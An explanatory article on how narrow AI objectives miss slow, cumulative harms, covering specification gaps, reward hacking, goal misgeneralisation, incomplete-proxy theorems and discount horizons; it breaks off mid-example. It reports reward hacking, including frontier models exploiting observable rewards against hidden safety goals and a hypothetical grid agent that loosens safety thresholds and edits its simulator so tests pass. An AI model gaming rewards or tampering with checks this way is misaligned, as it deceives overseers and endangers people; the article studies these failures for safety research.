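# How AI systems with narrow objectives miss long-term and slow-acting harms

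## What it means for an objective to leave a harm out

Many AI systems choose what to do by trying to make a number large. A video recommender looks for the clips with the most predicted clicks, and training pushes a chatbot towards replies that human raters prefer. Designers use these numbers because a computer can calculate them, but it can't calculate what they actually care about, such as whether viewers are glad they watched. Raising the number usually achieves some of what the designers care about, but it may also cause harm that the number doesn't reflect. The harms most easily missed this way take years to appear, build up in tiny amounts or reach people indirectly.

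The general problem has many names. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) lists specification gaming, reward hacking, outer misalignment and "goodharting", among others, and treats them as technically different versions of a similar failure. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) links failures to specify and check what a system should do to incidents among AI users, including cases of psychosis and suicide.

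### A feed that ranks by clicks

In YouTube's *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (2012), a notice to people who make videos, the company stated that its recommender served videos according to the number of clicks they received. The vocabulary of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and score, fits this set-up well enough. A *policy* is the rule that takes a system from its current situation to an action; here, from what the site knows about a viewer to the videos on the screen. A *reward function* assigns a number to each action in each situation, for instance 1 for a click and 0 for none. Training looks for a policy with a high expected total. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, write that total as

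J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

where π is the policy, r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards (at 0, only the immediate reward counts).

Clicks are the *proxy objective*, the measurable quantity that the system maximises. The *intended objective* is what the designers or the affected people want from the system, whether or not anyone has written it down. The difference between the two is the *specification gap*. A later account by YouTube gives an example. Someone looking for footage of a Wimbledon match clicks on a promising thumbnail and finds a person in a bedroom talking about the match. They try the next recommendation and find another fan talking, and each disappointing video adds a click.

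YouTube addressed this in 2012 by adding watch time, and views immediately dropped 20%. But people sometimes watch for hours and regret it. The company therefore began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, counted only the time they spent on videos they gave four or five, and trained a model to predict ratings for everyone who skipped the survey. Each proxy came closer to what the company wanted, but even the last one was incomplete, because a viewer may be very satisfied by a video claiming that the Earth is flat, which YouTube does not want to recommend. Here the designers and the viewer want different things, so anyone describing a specification gap has to say whose intended objective they mean.

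### When a gap does damage

A proxy score can differ from the intended score without changing which policy ranks highest. If the proxy score were always twice the intended score plus ten, the same policy would rank highest under both. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) define a "proxy gap" as the intended reward minus the proxy reward, but they therefore call a proxy misspecified only when it fails to preserve the order of preference.

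Skalse and colleagues use a cleaning robot to show when leaving something out of a reward is harmless and when it is harmful. A house has three rooms, and each clean room is worth one point to the owner. Suppose the owner rewards the robot for cleaning the attic and the bedroom but forgets the kitchen. Any choice that scores higher on this reward still leaves the house at least as clean. If the owner rewards only the attic, the robot scores higher for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, so a higher score can mean a dirtier house. As a rule of thumb, omissions are safe when everything left out is worth no more in total than any single thing kept in. Harms that build up can fail this test even when each instance, such as one bad recommendation, does almost no damage, because the rule counts their total.

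*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) gives a guarantee for a proxy that never differs from the intended score by more than some amount ε, whatever the system does. The policy with the best proxy score then has an intended score at most 2ε below the best possible, because the proxy can overrate the chosen policy by ε and underrate the best one by ε. But designers mostly check a proxy against behaviour they have already seen, and optimisation moves the system towards behaviour they have not seen, where the error may be far larger. The guarantee also doesn't help if the "intended score" in the calculation itself omits the harm.

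### Four ways a harm goes unregistered

Two feeds may do the same damage for different reasons, and the reason decides what would fix it.

Sometimes the system's *world model*, its internal representation of how its environment changes and responds to actions, cannot represent the harm. Maier, Maier and David (2025) point out in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that recommendations change what people do over time, while classical machine learning assumes that the system has no effect on the data it learns from. A recommender that treats a viewer's tastes as fixed cannot predict that it is narrowing them. Someone has to add the missing variable, because adjusting the weights in the objective will not help. Zhou, Chen and He (2026) prove in *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* that if two situations produce identical scores for every option but call for opposite choices, no weighting of those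 scores gets both right.

In other cases the information is available, but the objective gives it no weight. Facebook's *News Feed FYI* (2014) reports that posts with click-bait headlines rose in the feed because they got many clicks. Yet 80% of the time, the people Facebook surveyed preferred headlines that helped them decide whether to click. Facebook could see when readers clicked through and came straight back, but a score based only on clicks doesn't account for this. The fix here is to add the missing quantity to the objective, and Facebook proposed to look at how long people spent reading.

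An objective can give weight to a harm and still miss it if the harm falls beyond the *horizon*, the stretch of future that affects the system's choices. For example, a feed might lose points whenever a viewer closes an account, but count points only to the end of each session. If a viewer tires of click-bait over six months and then leaves, the feed loses no points in the earlier sessions that put them off. To account for this harm, the designers would need a longer horizon, or an early sign of departure to penalize instead.

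Other harms would count if anyone measured them. Zhou and colleagues mention a tutoring system that seems helpful while weakening a student's long-term learning. Its makers could add "what the student can do unaided in a year" to the objective, give it full weight and set the horizon to a year, but they would have no data to enter unless somebody tested the student a year later. YouTube's star ratings were an attempt to collect missing data.

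These omissions can occur together, in which case fixing only one may achieve nothing. For example, extending a feed's horizon by six months won't help it account for changes in users' tastes if its model predicts that those tastes will stay the same throughout.

Chang (2026), in *Architectural Wisdom*, proposes a way to reveal some of these omissions before a system runs. Designers would state three things about every objective: its temporal horizon, its "relational boundary" (whose welfare it includes), and which losses it treats as irreversible. They would have to record a justification for leaving any of them at zero. Chang judges that engagement feeds have too short a horizon and too narrow a boundary, since their objective covers the user's immediate behaviour and the platform's growth but omits the user's long-term cognitive health and the non-users whom misinformation affects. Stating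 these things is useful, and the boundary shows an important kind of omission, where whole groups of people get zero weight. It helps less when a variable or data is missing, because an objective can have a long stated horizon and a wide stated boundary while the system still receives no information about the harm. Chang concedes that some systems may be unable to supply the evidence the scheme needs, and offers neither formulas nor an empirical test.

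### What makes a harm slow

Four properties make a harm hard for a short-sighted objective to capture. It may be *delayed*, appearing long after the action. It may be *cumulative*, the sum of contributions that are each too small to notice. It may be *threshold-like*, with little visible change until a level beyond which the damage is large or permanent. It may be *indirect*, reaching people through intermediate causes. Any of these except a threshold is enough to make a harm slow. A system can cross a threshold in a second, but when the threshold comes at the end of a slow process, early measurements look reassuring.

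Chang's example of a patient with back pain has all of them. The patient takes a painkiller and feels better. Without the pain to prompt treatment, the underlying injury worsens. The dose goes up, and eventually the damage is beyond repair. A score for pain relief looks excellent at every step before the last.

Harms that are both cumulative and indirect are also hard to record as incidents, because they may not appear in any single event. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), an analysis of 1,901 AI incidents, sorts each incident by where the harm first arose: in the system's output, in people's use of it, or in wider systems such as labour markets and the information ecosystem. Its coding rules place any harm that exists only in aggregate in the last group.

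The definition is hard to apply when people come to like what happened to them. Suppose that over a year a feed turns a casual viewer into a devotee of flat-earth videos, and the viewer gives them five stars and is glad of the change. The change was delayed and cumulative, but the four properties cannot determine whether it was a harm, because they describe how an effect arrives and fit learning the violin equally well. The answer depends on the *baseline*, the reference state for the comparison. The year was a loss by the preferences the viewer had at the start but a gain by the ones they have now. Existing alignment methods mostly do not address the choice of baseline. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) observes that they assume a person with fixed, stable and consistent preferences, for whom both baselines would give the same answer.

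Letting the later self decide is clearly flawed because the system may have produced that self's approval. Chang uses the story of Odysseus, who had himself bound before he heard the Sirens because he could foresee that their song would capture his judgement. Refusing his later demands protects his agency. Yet always siding with the earlier self would condemn a good deal of education, including correction that a student resents at the time. It seems more promising to judge the change by how it came about, asking whether the person could see it happening and refuse it, and whether they would still approve if someone showed them how the feed had done it. Even that leaves out third parties, who never watched the videos. Evidence that a feed gradually shifted someone's tastes therefore shows a slow effect, but calling it a slow harm takes a further argument with a stated baseline and judge.

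### Reward hacking, misgeneralisation and plain error

According to Analytics India Magazine, DeepMind researchers distinguish between an AI system's ideal specification (what the designers want), its design specification (the blueprint they build from) and its revealed specification (how the system behaves). The specification gap is the difference between the ideal and design specifications, and it exists before any training begins.

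Reward hacking is a behaviour of a system, which *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes as finding an effective but unintended way to obtain reward, either because the scoring rule is flawed or because the environment contains bugs and loopholes. The paper notes that the boundary is fuzzy. Researchers disagree about how bad the result has to be. Skalse and colleagues call a proxy hackable if it ranks at least one pair of policies in the opposite order to the true reward. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use a stricter definition, in which the proxy must correlate with the true reward under some ordinary "base policy" and optimising it must lead to a worse outcome than that policy did. In their traffic simulation, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes as long as the cars drive roughly as people do. Training the cars to maximise speed breaks this correlation,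 and the resulting policy produces longer commutes than the human-like one.

Under that stricter definition, many slow harms do not count as hacking. A feed might serve people better than an unranked list and still reduce their sleep, year after year. Laidlaw and colleagues would not call this hacking, because the feed does better than the base policy, but people still lose sleep and the objective still leaves that harm out. A capable system can exploit such a gap. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that frontier models, with no training on the task, scored high on the reward they could observe while underperforming on safety objectives hidden from them.

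In goal misgeneralisation, the specified objective is correct but the system learns a different goal from it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives the example of a game-playing agent that earns reward only for collecting a coin. The agent learns to run to the end of the level instead, because in training doing so also got it the coin. Wang and colleagues count goal misgeneralisation among the synonyms or close relatives of reward hacking, but it needs a different fix. Rewriting the reward doesn't help, because the reward is already correct. The training has to include situations in which the intended goal and the learned one require different behaviour.

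*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes two experiments in which harm that arose under a correct reward could easily be mistaken for a fault in the objective. In one, an agent collects apples and picks up shields against monsters. The researchers trained it on episodes of 25 steps, when monsters were nearly always present, and tested it on episodes of 200. It kept collecting shields after the monsters were dead, when it could have been collecting apples. The reward was correct throughout, although the behaviour looks like the result of too short a horizon. Training on episodes of 100 steps fixed the problem because the agent then experienced a world without monsters. In the other experiment, an agent earns reward by chopping trees, which grow back faster when more of them are left. Once it became skilled, it usually felled every tree, then earned almost no reward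 for a long time before it learned restraint. When the researchers set regrowth on bare ground to zero, the forest never came back. The damage was delayed, cumulative and threshold-like, even though the reward favoured sustainable chopping all along.

Plain error is incompetence. For example, when Shah and colleagues turned a trained agent's view of its surroundings upside down, the agent got stuck. Maier and colleagues attribute such shortfalls to models too limited to represent the best solution, finite data, and training that stops short of the optimum. More capability tends to reduce these errors, but it can make the other failures worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) notes that if a system has a biased sense of what is rewarding, better predictions of the world may just help it plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

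One way to tell specification gaps from other failures is to imagine a perfect optimiser of the objective as written, including its time horizon, with full knowledge of the world. A perfect click-maximiser would serve more click-bait, so the click-ranked feed has a specification gap. The tree-chopper's failure came from learning, because a perfect optimiser of its objective would leave trees standing. The test also reclassifies some harms that a world model omits. If the objective penalises narrowed tastes but the recommender cannot predict them, an optimiser with full knowledge would avoid the harm, so the designers should work on the model rather than the objective.

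## Objectives that cover only part of what matters

Suppose a city wants an AI system to shorten commutes and cut carbon emissions from traffic. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) distinguishes three ways the designers could get the objective wrong. *Misweighting* means counting the right things in the wrong proportions, for example by giving too little weight to hard acceleration, which increases emissions. An *ontological* error means replacing the right quantity with another that seems to capture the same idea, such as using average speed instead of commute time. A *scope* error means measuring the right quantity over too small an area or too short a period. If monitoring every road costs too much, the city might monitor only the highways, and the system could then keep them clear by pushing congestion onto local streets.

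Many slow harms look like scope errors in time, where the objective measures the right kind of thing but over too short a period. The amount of evidence about scope errors in particular therefore matters.

### Nine flawed rewards

Before Pan and colleagues' study, researchers had many anecdotes about reward hacking but little systematic evidence of when it happens. Pan and colleagues wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for four simulations: cars merging onto a highway or passing through a bottleneck, a city's COVID restrictions, insulin doses for a patient with type 1 diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained systems on each proxy and scored the results on the true reward. They repeated the training with neural networks of different sizes, the largest having hundreds to thousands of times as many parameters as the smallest.

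| Simulation | Flaw in the proxy | Type | Did the true reward fall? | Was there a sudden shift? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | Misweighting | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for lane changes | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed instead of commute time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed counted only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
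| COVID | Too little weight on health | Misweighting | No | No |
| COVID | No political cost | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | Misweighting | No | No |
| Riverraid | An added penalty for shooting | Ontological | No | No |
| Insulin | Health risk instead of cost | Ontological | Yes | No |

Five of the nine proxies led to a low true reward, and in four of these the system's behaviour changed abruptly once the network passed a certain size. When the proxy was average speed, for example, small networks let a car merge, slightly slowing the traffic behind it. Large networks stopped the car on the ramp, which raised the average by letting the many cars on the main road keep their speed but left the passengers on the ramp stuck. A proxy marked "no" in the table can still lower the true reward with longer training, as the Riverraid proxy for smooth movement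 eventually did.

In the scope case, the reward covered speed only near the merge, although the true objective covered commutes and accelerations on the whole road. Delays elsewhere therefore did not lower the reward. Pan and colleagues judged 9 of 16 policies trained in this setting to be problematic, after setting aside ambiguous ones. But this was the only scope error among the study's nine proxy rewards, and it left out part of the road, not a period of time. Because none of the proxies ignored outcomes after a certain point, for instance by counting infections only in the first month of an epidemic, the study provides only an analogy for slow harms and did not test them.

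One COVID proxy also leaves out a whole consideration, political cost. Larger networks trained on it tightened restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because restrictions without visible signs of infection may cause unrest. The example is awkward because a system that guards against slow harm should act before the damage is visible.

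The insulin case depends even more on whose objective counts as the true one. Pan and colleagues took the view of a patient with little money and used the expected cost of treatment as the true reward. Larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used so much insulin that treatment cost more, even after subtracting $1,350 for each emergency visit avoided. Laidlaw and colleagues later swapped the roles in the same simulator, making health risk the true reward and the cost of insulin the proxy.

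The networks in this study were tiny, and its main finding is no longer surprising because frontier language models now exploit gaps in a reward without any training on the task, as *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* found. Later researchers have mostly used the same simulations to work on remedies. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), for example, applies a worst-case optimisation algorithm to the traffic and pandemic simulations.

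### A model of what omission costs

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, asked under what conditions an incomplete objective is bound to do harm. In their model, the state of the world is a list of numbers, one for each attribute that people care about. They assume that:

- True utility rises whenever any attribute rises and the others stay the same.
- Resources are limited, and every attribute uses some. Lowering one attribute therefore always frees something for the others.
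- Each attribute has a lower bound.
- The system's proxy depends on only some of the attributes, and rises with each of them.
- The system moves the world gradually from one possible state to another, and eventually gets the proxy as high as it can go.

The model has no chance events, and places no other restriction on how the system gets there.

They prove in Theorem 1 that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lower bound. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the system could lower it a little, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy and score higher, so the state would not be final.

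This need not be a disaster, as their example of a recommender shows. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and total utility is the sum of the four. Users have limited attention and the screen has limited space, so the squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality. Let the lower bounds be 0, and suppose the feed starts with high diversity and well-being, at (1, 1, 7, 7). If the system raises the two proxy attributes together and lets the other two fall together, it passes through these states:

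| Revenue, engagement quality, diversity, well-being | Proxy | Total utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 7, 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7, 7, 1, 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07, 7.07, 0, 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first, optimising the proxy raises total utility, because the feed had too little revenue and engagement quality. Beyond (5, 5, 5, 5), further optimisation lowers total utility, which is falling steeply by the end. It drops by almost 1.9 points while the proxy gains its last 0.14. To someone watching only the proxy, this last stretch would look like a system settling at its best score.

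The final total is the same whichever two attributes the proxy includes. A system that maximised only diversity and well-being would also finish at 14.1, with no revenue. Including any three of the four attributes raises the final total to 17.3, which is short of 20 but higher than at the start.

### How bad it can get

In Theorem 2, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss from maximising an incomplete proxy can be unlimited. For any level of utility, however low, maximising any such proxy will push true utility down to that level or below, provided that the lower bound of an omitted attribute is low enough. This holds exactly when the problem meets a condition called compactness, which roughly means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than the given level. Diminishing returns, where each further unit of resources adds less utility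 the more there is of an attribute, tend to produce compactness.

The harm from leaving an attribute out of the objective depends on how low that attribute can fall. *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) gives an example with two attributes, happiness (x) and beauty (y). True utility is x + y, the proxy is x alone, and a state is possible if 2ˣ + 2ʸ is at most 20. If beauty can't go below 0, the system ends with happiness at 4.25 and a total of 4.25. With a lower bound of −10, happiness ends at 4.32 and the total at −5.7. With a lower bound of −100, happiness is still 4.32, but the total is −95.7. In that last case, the system gives up 100 units of beauty for 0.07 units of happiness because its objective doesn't include beauty.

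Utility can't fall like this in the recommender example. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell present it as meeting the conditions of Theorem 2, but its resource limit squares each value, so a diversity of −7 would take up as much attention as a diversity of 7. Even with no lower bounds, the total could never drop below −20. Whether a real harm has a limit depends on the harm. A feed can't be less varied than one video on repeat, but it is much less clear how low community well-being can go.

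Neth raises two objections to using Theorem 2 as a general account of why proxies fail. First, the lower bounds may be high enough to prevent a loss. In the happiness example with bounds of 0, a world that starts at (3, 3) ends up worse, but one that starts at (2, 2) improves from 4 to 4.25. Second, compactness rules out any utility function with a limit on how bad things can get, yet proxies can clearly fail when there is such a limit.

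He proposes a condition, Actual Balance, that avoids both problems. It holds when some omitted attribute is currently above its minimum and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present. Together with Theorem 1, the condition implies that maximising the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than if the system had done nothing. It seems easiest to accept for things like users' sleep, since nothing else could make up for losing all of it. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The recommender loses utility without meeting it, since a feed with no diversity and 5.8 of everything else would still have a higher total than the starting 16.

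Neither paper specifies how quickly the loss occurs, so it could take a week or a century. Time in the model measures how far optimisation has progressed, not how long a harm takes to appear. The model can still represent a delayed harm with an extra attribute, such as community well-being in five years, as long as that attribute competes with something in the proxy.

### When omission is harmless

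The assumption most worth checking is that the omitted attributes compete for resources with those in the objective. Some don't. Making listeners' commutes longer would not help a music recommender meet its objective, so leaving commutes out is safe. Omitting an attribute that does compete can also be harmless if it matters less. In another of Neth's examples, x and y can add up to at most 5, true utility is x + 2y and the proxy is y. Maximizing y drives x to its minimum, which also maximizes true utility.

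Other attributes that the proxy leaves out rise and fall with it. If unhappy users cancel their subscriptions, a recommender can't have high revenue and low well-being for long, so maximising revenue will protect well-being to some extent. In the video game Riverraid, the proxy rewarded survival with as little shooting as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and earned points by passing checkpoints, so the score went up even though it was not in the proxy. A few agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, which kept it alive without playing. Such correlations protect less against slow harms, because users may cancel after the period the objective measures.

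A correlation between proxy and true reward before training is also little reassurance. Pan and colleagues found a significant positive correlation in most of their settings, including ones where the system went on to hack the reward. The correlation was lower in trained systems than early in training. Theorem 1 suggests that this happens because a strong optimiser searches for the unusual states where the proxy reward can rise while the true reward falls.

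An objective that includes every attribute can still be dangerous if its weights are wrong. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study proxies that rise with everything people care about but trade these things off at the wrong rates. They show that if people place very little value on some state where no attribute can improve without another getting worse, a proxy of this kind exists that will lead a powerful optimiser there. Their example is a restaurant system whose objective includes both meals served and customer satisfaction, but which sacrifices satisfaction completely. In the recommender, weights of 100 on revenue and engagement quality and 1 on diversity and well-being produce a final total of 14.3, barely better than leaving the last two out. Cross and colleagues do not show that training is likely to produce such proxies.

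### Freezing the rest, or changing the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two ways to relax the assumptions behind their result, both of which can make an incomplete proxy safe.

One remedy is to let the system's instructions refer to the full state of the world, so that the system can hold every omitted attribute constant. The proxy then equals true utility with the omitted attributes fixed at their present values, so any gain in the proxy is a real gain. Designers can approximate this with penalties for side effects, but it is hard to freeze a large and partly unknown set of attributes. Freezing them can also rule out improvement. In the recommender at (1, 1, 7, 7), diversity and well-being already take up 98 of the 100 available units. If they can't change, revenue and engagement quality can't both rise, and the total stays at 16, although a better feed would score 20.

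The alternative is to update the proxy. At regular intervals, a person looks at the state of the world so far and gives the system a new proxy, keeps the old one or switches the system off. Updating alone guarantees nothing, because in the worst case the system destroys a huge amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy before anyone can react. The safest choice is then to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore also assume that the system is *efficient*, meaning that it doesn't waste resources. An efficient recommender might still reduce diversity, but only to gain revenue or engagement quality.

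With that assumption, the person can choose a proxy that is safe for a while by including the attributes with the highest *sensitivity*, which is roughly how much utility an extra unit of resources would add if spent on that attribute. In the recommender at (1, 1, 7, 7), revenue and engagement quality have a sensitivity of 0.5, against 0.07 for diversity and well-being. The proxy should therefore start with revenue and engagement quality, and small, efficient steps that increase them raise total utility. At (5, 5, 5, 5), all four sensitivities are equal and total utility is no longer guaranteed to rise, so the person should stop the system there. The person must also update the proxy frequently relative to how fast the system changes the world, and the system must not interfere with the updates.

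Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also combine the two ideas. If the proxy always contains the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the system holds everything else constant, the world converges to the best possible state. This result also requires a few mathematical assumptions, mainly that returns diminish smoothly.

Neth points out that choosing the proxy this way requires measuring every attribute and its effect on true utility, but designers use proxies because they can't do that. He suggests a less demanding strategy of using the best proxy available, stopping when things get worse, and then trying to build a better one. This requires knowing only whether true utility is going up or down, but even this is hard to know when effects are delayed.

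The recommender example shows how much a delay can matter. Suppose the proxy rises by one point a month, and the designers can measure total utility perfectly but always four months late. Total utility peaks in month 8, but the designers don't see the peak until month 12, when the feed is at (7, 7, 1, 1) and total utility has fallen back to where it started. A few days later, diversity and well-being reach zero. Checking more often would not help, because each measurement would still be four months old. The designers would have to slow the system down or find an earlier sign of trouble.

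In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) describe a practical way to update an objective. They train a system on a flawed proxy and collect preferences between its behaviour and that of a reference policy, which might be an older system or a set of simple rules. From these preferences they learn a correction, which mainly lowers the reward where the proxy was too generous, and then repeat the process. On the tasks from Pan and colleagues, the method consistently matched or beat the alternatives, and it needed far fewer preferences than learning a reward from scratch. In these experiments, however, a statistical model supplied the preferences. A person comparing two runs could correct only for harms they could see in those runs or foresee from them.

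### Catastrophe without competing attributes

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) reach a similarly bleak conclusion without assuming that attributes compete or that utility can fall forever. They keep the true reward between −1 and 1 and consider objectives that score outcomes regardless of the actions that led to them.

Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe using two baselines. The first is the best a policy can do with no information about the world or what the designers want. A robot with an untrained network, for instance, will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The second is the result of a highly capable system maximising a reward unrelated to the designers' wishes, which might change the world beyond recognition. They set a safety threshold between the two and call anything below it catastrophic.

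They then ask how much information about the true reward a proxy must contain for a highly capable system to stay above the threshold. Their lower bound, in bits, is

D / p

where p is the highest chance that a capable system could bring about any one particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. D measures the distance between the safety threshold and what an unrelated reward would achieve, and it grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The designers have to identify a safe outcome, which takes many bits. Since that outcome will probably turn out to be unattainable, they also need a long list of alternatives.

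The bound can be small. If the threshold is 0.5, the term for an unrelated reward is 0.01 and p is one in a million, it is about 2.3 million bits, or 0.3 megabytes, although the theorem doesn't show that this much would be enough. But Marklund and colleagues suggest that for a coding agent, describing one outcome might take terabytes and the list might need millions or billions of outcomes. The claim that a safe objective is out of reach depends on these estimates as much as on the theorem.

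It also makes the strong assumption that the true rewards of different outcomes are statistically independent, so learning that one outcome is terrible reveals nothing about any other. Real preferences are related. Someone who hates a blackout in January, for example, will also hate one in February. In an extension, Marklund and colleagues let similar outcomes share a reward, but the rewards of different groups remain independent. They argue that this may not shorten the list much, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. They leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to future work.

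The two models imply different precautions. If Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's conditions hold, designers should look for an omitted attribute that competes with the proxy and could fall a long way. On Marklund and colleagues' account, no list of such attributes would be enough, and designers should limit how hard the system optimises. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any amount of information, however small, some proxy and some limit on optimisation together beat the harmless baseline, as long as some of the best uninformed policies turn out better than others. Similarly, the recommender would reach the best total if it stopped at a proxy score of 10. But the proof only establishes that a good limit exists, and designers would still have to find it.

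Both results assume a fixed objective. Marklund and colleagues expect continually updating the objective to work better, but leave open when this would prevent a catastrophe. One of their examples suggests how updating could fail. A coding agent maintains the software for an energy grid and is rewarded for having fewer outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It also modifies the simulator so that the tests still pass. The risk of a catastrophic blackout grows, but anyone reviewing the objective each month would see fewer outages and a perfect test record.

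## Objectives that stop counting too soon

The energy-grid agent's monthly reviews look perfect because the blackout hasn't happened yet. A heavy penalty for blackouts would help only if the objective still counted rewards at the time of the blackout. Many objectives stop counting much sooner, often without anyone having chosen the cutoff.

### What a discount factor does to next year

In a reinforcement learning system's total reward, the discount factor γ shrinks later rewards by giving a reward t steps away a weight of γᵗ. A system with γ = 0 is *myopic*, meaning it counts only the immediate reward.

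When γ is below 1, the weights of all future steps add up to 1/(1−γ), which is called the *effective horizon*. At γ = 0.99 it is 100 steps, so a reward of 1 at every step for ever has the same total as 100 undiscounted rewards of 1. A reward 100 steps away still has a weight of 0.37, so the effective horizon isn't a sharp cut-off. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses a stricter measure, the number of steps needed to cover all but a chosen fraction of the total weight. At γ = 0.99, covering 99% of the weight takes 459 steps.

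Suppose that each step is a day and that an action causes harm exactly a year later:

| γ | Effective horizon | Weight of a harm 365 days away | Largest harm in a year that a gain of 1 today outweighs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 days | 0.00000000000000002 | About 50 quadrillion |
| 0.99 | 100 days | 0.026 | About 39 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 days | 0.69 | About 1.4 |

Even a discount factor of γ = 0.99 per day makes a system accept a harm of 38 a year from now for a gain of 1 today. The length of a step matters just as much. If a feed makes 100 recommendations a day to each user and each one counts as a step, even γ = 0.999 gives an effective horizon of only ten days, and a harm a year away has practically no weight.

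A slightly longer horizon can also make behaviour worse. In an example from *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a system chooses between two branches, one of which gives rewards of 0, then 50, then −50. With a discount factor of γ, that branch is worth 50γ − 50γ², which is close to zero when γ is very small, rises to 12.5 at γ = 0.5, and falls back to zero at γ = 1. The system therefore picks the branch only at intermediate values of γ, where the discounted gain is well above the discounted loss.

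Designers often have technical reasons for a low γ. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that discounting keeps the total reward finite in tasks that never end and gives strong guarantees that certain algorithms will converge. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) notes that γ also affects how stable training is, and that researchers have come to treat it as a setting to tune. *Challenges to Solving Combinatorially Hard Long-Horizon Deep RL Tasks* (2022) tested the effect of γ on three tasks lasting up to 2,000 steps, where the goal was the undiscounted total reward. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 a thousand steps away counts for about 0.00004. Yet training with a lower γ gave better final results on all three tasks, even by the undiscounted score. So an engineer who cares about the whole period may still have good reason to train with a shorter horizon.

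*General Discounting versus Average Reward* points out that discounting only appears to avoid choosing a horizon, and that for every effective horizon there is a task that needs a longer one.

### Horizons that nobody chose

Training usually divides experience into episodes and adds up the reward within each. Nothing that happens after the last step affects the total, whatever the discount factor γ. In *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction*, Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026) trained a music recommender to maximise what they call long-term user satisfaction. Each track earned 1 point if the listener liked it and up to 0.1 for how much of it they played. An episode was one unbroken run of recommended tracks. With γ at 0.9, the effective horizon was ten tracks, or roughly half an hour of music.

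Recommenders usually have an even shorter horizon. Matveev and colleagues compare their method with next-item prediction, a common way to train recommenders that they call myopic. Such a model has no stated horizon, but ranking items by its predictions amounts to a horizon of one step. *Contextual bandits*, a popular family of methods, also have a one-step horizon because they assume each new situation is independent of what the system did before.

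The data may also arrive too late to use. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem at Spotify, which wanted to recommend podcasts that people would keep returning to over 60 days. A newly released show doesn't have 60 days of data. Waiting for it would slow learning by weeks, but signals available before the next user arrives, such as clicks, favour very short-term goals.

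Even a system trained with a long horizon may have to win a short experiment before a company adopts it. In an *A/B test*, a company gives two versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of users and compares the results. Goli, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*, note that many business experiments run for days or weeks, and that many firms call an experiment "long-run" if it reaches statistical significance. Meta's data scientists, quoted in *Analytics at Meta* (2023), describe a test of sending Facebook users fewer notifications. People used Facebook less at first, so a two-week test would have favoured the version with more notifications. The team kept the experiment going for a year, by which time usage had recovered and risen above that of the comparison group.

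The shortest of these limits tends to determine how far ahead the objective counts. Raising γ to 0.999 makes little difference to a recommender whose episodes end after 20 songs. But a short horizon does no damage if the reward at its end reflects what comes afterwards. *Improving Long-Term Metrics in Recommendation Systems using Short-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains that even a myopic system would act optimally if each reward included the discounted value of the situation the action leads to, assuming the best possible policy from then on. Designers don't know that value, so they have to estimate it or find a surrogate, an early measurement that stands in for the later outcome.

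### A burden that builds up

The harm in the table above came all at once. Now suppose an app can send each user one promotional message a day. Each message gains 1 point in clicks but makes the user slightly more likely to ignore the app, which loses 0.02 points a day from then on.

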